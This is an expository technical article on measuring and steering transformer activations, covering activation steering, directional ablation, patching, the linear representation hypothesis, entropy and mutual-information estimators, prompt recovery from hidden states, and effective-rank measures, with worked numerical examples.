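# Measuring and steering the internal activations of transformers

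## What activations are, and what adding a vector to them does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Between input and output, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, with one list per word or fragment at each stage of the computation. Researchers record activations, summarise them with statistics such as entropy, and sometimes change them while the model is running. The simplest change, called activation steering, is to add a fixed vector to the activations without changing the trained weights, and then look at what the model writes.

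### From tokens to a prediction

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and a run starts by looking up the embeddings of the tokens in the input. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,600 in the largest. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the vectors in large models can have tens of thousands of numbers.

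The vectors then go through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors write "feedforward network"). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write both steps as additions. If x is the vector for one token on its way into a layer, then

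y = x + Attention(x and the vectors of the tokens before it)

z = y + MLP(y)

and z goes on to the next layer. Neither block overwrites anything. At any depth, a token's vector is its embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added, and Elhage and colleagues' name for this running sum is the residual stream. The stream does no computing of its own. Blocks read from it, which means that they multiply it by a matrix of weights, and they add their results back.

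Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each attention block has several heads, and each head computes weights over the current token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of their linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Information therefore never moves from a later token to an earlier one. The MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix.

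Because the stream is a sum, anything added to it stays available to all later layers unless a later block cancels it by adding the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this. They also point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get the same model, so there is no reason to expect number 412 of the 768 to mean anything by itself. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers.

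The model normalises a copy of the stream before passing it to a block. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each one. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and other later models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. Leaving the learned scale aside, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13). So a block receives the stream's direction but not its length, although the stream itself keeps its length.

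After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model draws the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs again.

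### Comparing vectors and comparing predictions

The inner product of two vectors, a·b, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 1), it is 6 + 4 = 10. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its inner product with itself, so the norm of a is 5. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by both norms, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. For a and b, it is 10 / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.89. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

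*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training does not settle the geometry at the output end of the model, so cosines there are less objective than they look. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix, and the final activations by the matrix that compensates for it, leaves every next-token probability the same but can change the cosines. For example, a shear that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the cosine between the two from 0 to 0.71. Park and colleagues propose a different inner product, estimated from the unembedding matrix, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its gender, are at right angles. Most work on steering still uses the ordinary cosine. A right angle is also weak evidence of anything in a space with thousands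 of dimensions, because random directions there are nearly perpendicular anyway.

The usual measure of how much a prediction has changed is the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is a token's probability under one distribution and q its probability under the other. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an intervention changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the KL divergence from the original to the changed distribution is about 0.085. In the other direction it is about 0.092, so reports of a KL divergence have to state the order. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. The KL divergence measures the size of a change but doesn't show which tokens became more likely. Starting from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), a move to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) gives the same KL divergence as a move to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), even if the second token is polite and the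 third is an insult.

### Adding, removing and replacing

The basic steering step is

h' = h + c·v

where h is the activation of one token at one layer, v is the steering vector, with as many numbers as h, and c is the strength. Whoever runs the intervention also has to choose the layer and the token positions that receive the vector. The weights stay as they were. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, compare their steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", constants that the model seems to have acquired for the length of a run. In their best-known example the prompt is "I hate you because". The unsteered model went on with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen"; with a vector made by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", it wrote "you are so beautiful" and more in that vein.

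An added vector can affect the output by two routes. Part of it travels down the stream to the unembedding and shifts the logits directly. It also changes what every later block reads, at that token and, through attention, at the tokens after it, which changes what those blocks add to the stream. An experiment by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, suggests how much the indirect route can matter. They searched for vectors that would make the smallest GPT-2 produce a given sentence word for word, and scored the results with BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs to 100. Vectors added at every step in layer 6 or 7 of 12 scored 100, while vectors added just before the unembedding scored 6.72. The low score is expected, because a constant added at that point shifts the logits by the same amounts at every step, which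 cannot produce a specific sequence of words. Reproducing a sentence is an unusual goal, though, and shifting the topic or tone depends less on the later layers.

Because normalisation passes only an activation's direction to each block, adding the same vector has much less effect on a longer activation. Adding (0, 2) to an activation of (3, 4) turns it by about 10 degrees, while adding it to (30, 40) turns it by little more than 1 degree. If c is very large, normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream, and later blocks receive something close to v alone.

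Published methods choose the terms in the equation differently. The table compares the methods used by Turner and colleagues, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2023), and Ong, Sim and colleagues (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026).

| Work | Steering vector v | Strength c | Example of a layer | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
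| Turner and colleagues | Difference between the activations on two prompts | Typically below 15 | 16, for a "weddings" vector in GPT-2-XL | A few positions in the user's prompt |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Mean difference over many contrastive pairs | −1 and 1 in multiple-choice tests | 13, in Llama 2 7B | Every token after the prompt |
| Ong and colleagues | Difference of means, rescaled to norm 1 | A coefficient times a scaling factor for the layer | 16 of 34, in Gemma-3-4B | Every token, in prompt and answer |

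A strength of 2 is therefore not the same push in any two of these set-ups.

Removing a direction from an activation h means subtracting h's component along that direction. For a vector u of norm 1, the result is h' = h − (h·u)u. With h = (3, 4) and u = (0, 1), this gives (3, 0). Unlike adding a vector, removal requires no choice of strength, because the amount subtracted at each token depends on that token's component along u. Adding −c·v instead shifts every token's activation by the same amount, which can turn a positive component along v negative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a direction for positive versus negative sentiment and found that classification of film-review sentences lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone, which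 shows that the relevant information need not be at the tokens where a reader would expect it. Later blocks can write a removed direction back into the stream, so some researchers apply the removal to the output of every block.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying the output of one MLP block from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the prediction from Italy to France. The patch transfers everything in the copied activation, including information the researcher may not want, but the model did produce that activation from a real text, whereas steering produces h + c·v, which may not match the activation from any text. A hybrid method swaps only the component along u and keeps the rest of the original activation. Researchers mostly use patching to find out which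 part of a network carries a piece of information, and steering to change behaviour across many prompts.

### Where the method came from, and the hypothesis behind it

This vector arithmetic is older than transformer language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", and by 2016 computer vision researchers were adding a smile direction to the internal vectors of image generators. The Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 used a classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find a vector for each sentence, with a separate optimisation for each one. They then subtracted the average vector for 100 negative restaurant reviews from the average for 100 positive ones, and the result could flip the sentiment of a new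 sentence. In 2023 Turner and colleagues got a usable vector without optimisation, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. Later that year Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any single pair. The idea behind this work, by then known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space.

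Park and colleagues separate three readings of the hypothesis. On the subspace reading, the differences between matched pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, all lie along one line. On the measurement reading, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) can tell whether the concept is present. On the intervention reading, which steering depends on, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Park and colleagues prove that the three readings are connected, but only for the final activation, just before the unembedding. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that some authors cite the proof for intermediate layers, which it does not cover. Steering is usually done in those layers, so support for it there has to come from experiments.

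Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), states the linear representation hypothesis as two properties. Concepts combine by addition, and a concept's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. When we adjust the strength c, we assume the second property, so doubling the vector should give more of the same behaviour. However, Hewitt, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), constructed a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths.

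It is less clear how much of a network has to be linear for the hypothesis to count as true. A strong version covers all the features that a network uses, and a weak version covers only some. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, and that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same. The result can also depend on how the feature is defined. Linear probes on a small transformer trained on Othello games told black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when researchers used them to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. Similarly, a steering vector that works is evidence about one concept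 in one model at one layer.

Researchers who work with activations describe them, intervene on them, and check what the intervention did. Describing them means computing statistics over many activations, such as the number of directions they occupy, and doesn't change the model. To intervene, a researcher chooses v, c, a layer and a set of token positions. The equation specifies how h changes at one point but not how that change affects the output of dozens of later blocks, so the effect has to be checked separately. For example, Ong and colleagues mention a case in which steering a model to be more concise also made it seem less expert.

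## Deciding what the entropy of an activation means

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so a single activation has none. To report an entropy, a researcher must first choose a distribution, for example by taking 1,000 prompts, treating them as equally likely, and recording the last token's activation at some layer for each. Several different quantities are then called entropy, and the two textbook ones are almost uninformative about a trained network.

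### Shannon entropy and differential entropy

Shannon entropy applies to a variable with separate possible values. If the value x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,000 equally likely prompts have log2(1000), or about 9.97 bits. A trained network with no randomness always maps the same prompt to the same activation. If it also maps different prompts to different activations (that is, if the map is injective), the 1,000 prompts become 1,000 distinct, equally likely vectors, and their entropy is again about 9.97 bits. This value is the same at every layer where the map is injective, however good the model is, because it depends only on the number of prompts.

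Mutual information has the same problem. Between an input X and an activation T it is

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

where H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows X. In a deterministic network nothing remains, so the mutual information is H(T), which is 9.97 bits once more. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) counts it as an important property of mutual information that invertible transformations leave it unchanged. But an injective network is an invertible transformation of its inputs, so the same property makes the number constant.

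Since activations are lists of real numbers, it is tempting to treat them as continuous and use differential entropy, which replaces the probabilities with a density and the sum with an integral:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Differential entropy depends on the unit of measurement. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits, but spread between 0 and 2 it has 1 bit, and between 0 and ½ it has −1 bit. The effect adds up over dimensions, so doubling every activation in a space of 4,096 dimensions adds 4,096 bits, but no information, since the doubling can be undone. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found that the average length of the last token's activation grew with depth in all the Llama 3 and Qwen models it examined. This growth alone would raise differential entropy from layer to layer, even though each block normalises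 the length of its input before using it.

Differential entropy also fails when activations don't vary in every direction. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, it is ½ log det(2πeΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix. The determinant of Σ is the product of the variances along the principal axes of the activations. The activations of 1,000 prompts vary along at most 999 axes, so in 4,096 dimensions the other 3,097 variances are zero. This makes the determinant zero and the entropy minus infinity. Adding a small constant to every variance makes the entropy finite, but its value then depends largely on the constant. Reducing the constant from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ lowers the entropy by about 10,300 bits.

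If the input is continuous too, as researchers usually assume for images, the mutual information can be infinite. Under the general definition in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), it is the upper limit of the values obtained by dividing the ranges of both variables into finitely many pieces and computing the mutual information between the pieces. For example, if the input is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the network simply doubles it, dividing each range into two equal pieces gives 1 bit, 1,024 pieces give 10 bits, and the value keeps growing without limit. According to a theorem restated in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the mutual information is also infinite for almost all weights in networks with common smooth non-linear functions, such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A language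 model that receives text has discrete inputs, so the problem there is that the mutual information is constant, not that it is infinite.

### What the usual remedies measure

The oldest remedy is binning, which divides each coordinate's range into intervals and counts how many activations fall in each cell. Suppose four prompts have the values 0.12, 0.17, 0.61 and 0.93 on one coordinate. Two bins between 0 and 1 give an entropy of 1 bit, ten bins give 1.5 bits, and a hundred bins give 2 bits, which is log2(4), the maximum for four prompts. So the result measures how closely the activations cluster at the chosen resolution. The bins also follow the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream.

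With many dimensions, the entropy estimated by binning is usually close to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Two bins on each of 4,096 coordinates make 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, so any two of 1,000 activations will rarely share a cell unless a few extreme values stretch the bins. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in a much smaller network that classified handwritten digits. With only two bins per neuron, the entropy stayed close to ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats, at every layer and throughout training.

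Another remedy is to add random noise. If S is an activation and Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension, activations much closer together than σ become hard to tell apart, and the mutual information between S and S + Z is finite. For Gaussian activations with covariance Σ, it is

½ log det(I + Σ/σ²)

where I is the identity matrix. An axis with variance λ contributes ½ log(1 + λ/σ²), so an axis with no variance contributes 0 instead of minus infinity. But the answer depends on σ, and so can the ranking of two layers. Suppose layer A has variances of 100 and 0.01 along two axes, and layer B has 4 and 4. With σ = 1, A scores 3.3 bits and B scores 2.3. With σ = 0.1, A scores 7.1 and B scores 8.6. Anyone comparing layers should therefore set σ relative to the typical length of an activation at each layer, because with a fixed σ the longer activations of late layers score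 higher for their length alone.

The formula is also easy to misread on a finite sample. If the activations of 1,000 prompts have a variance of 1 along each of 999 axes and σ is 1, it gives about 500 bits, but 1,000 prompts can carry at most 9.97 bits. The formula is for a Gaussian cloud, and these activations are 1,000 separate points, so the 500 bits describe the volume over which the points spread.

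Ordinary networks don't have this noise, so the number describes a slightly different network. To deal with this, Goldfeld and colleagues trained with the noise in place. Their digit classifier made 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1 and 2,200 with σ = 0.5, so small amounts did little harm. Dropout, a common training method, also adds noise by randomly switching neurons off. But Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that ordinary dropout leaves an infinite mutual information infinite, because there is always some chance that every neuron stays on. Multiplying the activations by continuous random noise makes it finite.

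Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins by measuring the distance from each activation to its closest neighbours, inferring the local density from it, and averaging the logarithms of those densities. They still estimate differential entropy, so their results depend on the unit, and they need enough samples for the neighbours to be close. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, compared general-purpose estimators with one that exploits known added noise. For a leading estimator that smooths the samples into a density, the guaranteed error shrinks at a rate of roughly n^(−1/d) with n samples in d dimensions. Halving that error takes about 1,000 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as many in 4,096. A nearest-neighbour method had a better theoretical guarantee but did worse in simulations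 than the noise-based estimator. Even the noise-based estimator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension, and the paper includes a proof that any good estimator for this problem must.

Rounding can also be part of the network itself. A quantised network rounds each activation to one of 2^k levels as it runs and passes the rounded values to the next layer. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks of this kind and counted how many inputs led to each state, which gives the Shannon entropy exactly. Rounding the recorded activations of a finished network is still binning, because that network computed with the unrounded values.

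### The information-bottleneck dispute

The choice of estimator was central to a long argument about whether networks learn by discarding information about their input. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that each layer acts as an information bottleneck, which keeps what helps to predict the label and discards the rest. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this two years later in *Opening the Black Box*. They trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons on 4,096 binary patterns, and estimated mutual information by sorting each neuron's activations into 30 bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about the label. Their estimated information about the input then fell for most of the rest of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this fall compression and argued that it helps networks generalise to new data.

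Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has no upper limit, and saw no compression. They attributed the original result to tanh, which pushes activations towards −1 and 1 and so into the outermost bins. Lorenzen and colleagues recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the public review that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that did show compression. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression. Later studies also disagreed about whether it occurs.

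Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true mutual information could not have fallen. With 4,096 equally likely inputs and a deterministic tanh network, it is ln(4096), or 8.3 nats, for practically any weights. When they repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened out at 8.3. The measured values had fallen because the activations of inputs with the same label were moving closer together. Their smallest example is a single noisy neuron with the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. When the noise is small enough to keep all four outputs apart, the output carries 2 bits about the input. This drops to about 0.8 bits once training has pushed the first three outputs together. With more noise, those three are indistinguishable from the start, so the mutual information only rises as the classes separate. Whether training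 shows compression can therefore depend on the noise level σ.

The link between compression and generalisation also looked weak. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the tanh neurons away from their limits, compression almost disappeared, while test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. Exact counts by Lorenzen and colleagues partly supported both sides. Compression appeared in the output layer in every experiment, in the last hidden layer with tanh, and in no hidden layer with ReLU. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at low precision. However, Adilova and colleagues found compression in networks with continuous dropout noise, in a case where binning showed none. In most of these experiments compression meant clustering, and any claim of compression should state the network and resolution it applies to.

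Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) revived the idea for large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. Their estimator rescales each activation to length 1, compares it with a set of random directions, and spreads it over them with a softmax, so that each direction acts as a soft bin. They then compute how much the entropy of the averaged result drops when they look at one token, or one short sequence of tokens, at a time. During OLMo2 7B's pretraining, this quantity first rose and then fell. A related measure, of how well the activations separate preferred responses from others, correlated with benchmark performance across 47 models (r = 0.76). The information about the current token can fall because the same token's activations vary more with context, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten the prompt.

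### Why a transformer's activations identify the prompt

The calculation with 1,000 prompts assumed that the network is injective, meaning that different prompts give different activations at the last token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this holds for transformer language models with probability one. The theorem applies to models with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, in which each token receives information only from earlier ones. It also requires all components to be real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness, which excludes ReLU), initial weights drawn from a continuous random distribution, and training by finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

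The proof starts with two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights separate the two prompts, for instance by making an attention head at the last token attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all of them at once. Training doesn't undo the separation, because apart from a negligible set of starting points, a gradient-descent step cannot map a region of weights with volume to one without.

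Von Strauss extends the theorem to individual layers, showing that at each layer either some pair of prompts collides for all weights, or almost no weights produce a collision. Collisions are unavoidable at the embeddings, for example, because before the first attention block the last token's vector is the same for all prompts that end in that token. He also argues that the result holds for Adam, the optimiser used to train most large models, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

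Computers round, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that activations stay distinct in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts pairwise, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collision at any layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared another 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was only 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Reducing the weights to 4 bits caused no collisions either, but rounding the activations can. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 8 bits, all prompts stayed distinct, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs merged, mostly in the deeper layers. Among 100,000 equally likely prompts, merging 1,713 separate pairs would reduce the entropy by only about 0.03 bits out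 of 16.6.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the prompts, using an algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting activation matches the recorded one. It reconstructed all of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the activations at every position, and there is still no efficient way to recover a prompt from the last activation alone. How easily the text can be recovered depends on the method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on ten-token prompts and got 66.9% of them exactly right. With more steps and more candidates per token, they got 97.5%, although the activations held the same information both times. A linear probe can likewise fail to find a fact that the activation contains.

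If the entropy of the activations is the same at every layer, a measured difference between layers must come from their geometry or from the estimator. This applies to matrix-based entropy, which varies with depth in the two models charted in *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026). It also applies to the entropy of binary codes. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), Cho, Yang and colleagues trained a small network to encode each activation of Llama 3.2 1B as a string of zeros and ones and then reconstruct it. The entropy of these codes was higher in deeper layers. It fell when the prompt contained more worked examples of a task, and Cho and colleagues concluded that models learn from such examples by removing information. Since the prompt remains recoverable, a safer reading is that the activations became easier to describe approximately.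 The estimates also depend on the training objective. On artificial data with a known entropy, they were accurate when training penalised the entropy of the codes and correlations between their digits, and clearly too high without those penalties.

### Next-token entropy and attention entropy

Two other entropies are well defined without bins or noise, because the model computes a probability distribution. Next-token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the softmax output, and it measures how spread out the model's prediction is after one prompt. For example, probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of about 1.2 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 bits for three tokens. The most probable token can still be wrong when the entropy is low, and like the KL divergence, the entropy doesn't show which tokens are likely.

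*Entropy-Lens* (2025) also uses Rényi entropy, a family with an adjustable parameter α:

H_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1, and larger values of α give more weight to the most likely tokens. For the same three probabilities, it is 0.97 bits at α = 2 and approaches 0.59 bits as α grows, a limit that depends only on the probability of the most likely token.

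Attention entropy is the entropy of the weights that one head assigns to the current and earlier tokens. Four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.24 bits. The maximum grows with position, from 0 bits at the first token to 10 bits at the 1,024th, so an average over a whole text mixes values with very different maximums. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention but doesn't depend on the vectors that the head moves, so a head with spread-out attention can still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

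### Choosing a quantity

| Question | Quantity | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do any of these prompts give the same activation? | Smallest distance between activations | Prompts, layer and numerical precision |
| How well can one tell the prompts apart at limited precision? | Mutual information with added noise | σ relative to the length of the activations |
| Do activations with the same label cluster? | Binned entropy, or distances within and between labels | Bin width and range |
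| Over how many directions do the activations spread? | Matrix-based entropy or effective rank | Formula and any centring or scaling |
| Is a particular fact easy to read from the activation? | Accuracy of a linear probe on new prompts | Accuracy expected by chance |
| How undecided is the model about the next token? | Next-token entropy | Prompts and positions |
| How widely does a head spread its attention? | Attention entropy | Head and token position |

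The choice of entropy measure matters in a steering experiment. Adding the same vector to every prompt's activation shifts all the activations equally, so the Shannon entropy, the differential entropy and the mutual information with added noise stay the same at that layer, whatever the steering strength. A binned entropy can change because the activations have moved relative to the bins, and so can an estimate that rescales activations to length 1. Removing a direction flattens the distribution along one axis, so the differential entropy drops to minus infinity even if the model's output hardly changes. The injectivity theorem doesn't help interpret a steered activation, because it covers only activations that come from prompts and a steered one may not match any. Comparing next-token entropy with and without the vector shows whether steering made the model more or less certain, and the KL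 divergence between the two predictions measures how far the prediction moved.

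## Computing entropy and effective rank from eigenvalues

Matrix-based entropy applies an entropy formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix of inner products, so it measures how evenly a set of activations spreads over its directions. It needs neither bins nor added noise, because it doesn't estimate a distribution over activations. Effective rank expresses the same kind of information as a count. An effective rank of 12 means the activations spread roughly as widely as they would over 12 equally used directions.

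### The procedure

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use this procedure:

1. Stack N activations as the rows of a matrix Z, which then has N rows and D columns.
2. Form K = ZZᵀ. The entry in row i and column j of K is the inner product of activations i and j.
3. Find the eigenvalues of K and divide each by their sum. The resulting shares p are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities.
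4. Take the Rényi entropy of the shares, S_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α).

Each eigenvalue is the part of the activations' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much of the total as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If N is larger than D, using ZᵀZ takes less computation and gives the same non-zero eigenvalues.

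For the two activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), K has 5s on its diagonal and 4s elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. At α = 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy, which is 0.325 nats here. At α = 2, the formula becomes −log Σ p², which gives 0.198 nats. The α = 2 entropy can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of K. That sum is 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82, and dividing it by 10², the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, gives 0.82, the same as 0.9² + 0.1².

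K has at most min(N, D) non-zero eigenvalues, so the entropy can't exceed log min(N, D). For 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, this ceiling is again 9.97 bits. Matrix-based entropy reaches it only if all the activations have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Some researchers divide the entropy by this ceiling to get a normalised value between 0 and 1.

### Four measures and their names

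The singular values of Z are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K, so in the example they are 3 and 1. At least four measures convert singular values into a count of directions. The first divides each singular value by their sum, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and raises e to the power of the Shannon entropy of these shares. The second does the same with the squared singular values, whose shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The third, the participation ratio, is one over the sum of the squares of these last two shares, or 1 / (0.81 + 0.01). The fourth is one over the larger of them, or 1 / 0.9.

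| Measure | Singular values 3 and 1 | One singular value of 100 and 99 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 1.75 | 19.7 |
| Exponential of the entropy of their squares | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| One over the largest share of the squares | 1.11 | 1.01 |

The second measure is the exponential of matrix-based entropy at α = 1, and the participation ratio is the exponential of the same entropy at α = 2. The values never increase from the top of the table to the bottom. All four measures are equal only when all non-zero singular values are equal.

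Several of these quantities are called "effective rank". *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the unsquared entropy version, following Roy and Vetterli, who introduced it in 2007. *The Entropic Bound for Transformers* (Yoon, 2026) uses it for both entropy versions and calls the squared one the "energy" effective rank. It calls one over the largest share the stable rank. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) calls that same quantity "EffRank" and proves that it lies between the square root of the participation ratio and the participation ratio itself. In the example, it is 1.11, which is between 1.10 and 1.22.

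The confusion affects a theorem in *Layer by Layer*, which states that the effective rank is a lower bound on exp(S₁), the exponential of the entropy at α = 1. Skean and colleagues cite Roy and Vetterli's definition, but under that definition the example gives an effective rank of 1.75 and an exp(S₁) of 1.38, so the inequality is reversed. The proof assumes that the singular values and the eigenvalues, which are their squares, both sum to 1. That is possible only if there is a single non-zero singular value. With singular values of 0.75 and 0.25, the squares sum to 0.625, and dividing them by this sum gives 0.9 and 0.1, which are less even than the original shares. Squaring always shifts weight towards the larger values, so Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is an upper bound on exp(S₁). With the squared version the two sides are equal, and with either of the remaining measures the inequality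 holds as printed.

Skean and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a large effective rank implies a high entropy. The last column of the table is a counterexample, with an effective rank of 19.7 but an entropy of only 0.10 nats, out of a possible 4.6.

Two formulas can also rank the same data in opposite orders. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that reasons by repeatedly updating its activations before it writes an answer. The paper computed entropy from the squared singular values and effective rank from the unsquared ones. On school mathematics and Python problems, activations that led to correct answers had higher entropy and lower effective rank than those that led to wrong answers. Du and colleagues read this as richer information with less noise. This combination would be impossible if both numbers came from the same shares.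 Since unsquared values give much more weight to weak directions, the lower effective rank may only mean that the correct runs had less spread in those directions.

### Choices before the eigenvalues

Centring means subtracting the average activation from every row of Z. Without it, the eigenvalues also reflect how far the average activation is from zero. Suppose each of 100 activations is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and its own vector of length 1, and all 101 vectors are at right angles to each other. The exponential of the entropy is 1.1 before centring and 99 after it. Skean and colleagues call ZᵀZ a covariance matrix, which is correct (up to a constant) only for centred data, but their formula in *Layer by Layer* does not include centring. Wang and colleagues do centre their activations.

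The exponential of the entropy also depends on whether tokens have equal weight. The last column of the table describes 100 token vectors at right angles to each other, one of length 100 and 99 of length 1. The long vector accounts for 99% of the total squared length, so the exponential of the entropy is 1.1. Without that vector, it is 99. Centring leaves the result at 1.1, but rescaling every token to length 1 raises it to 100. There is a case for rescaling, because each block normalises its input anyway, but the result then describes only directions.

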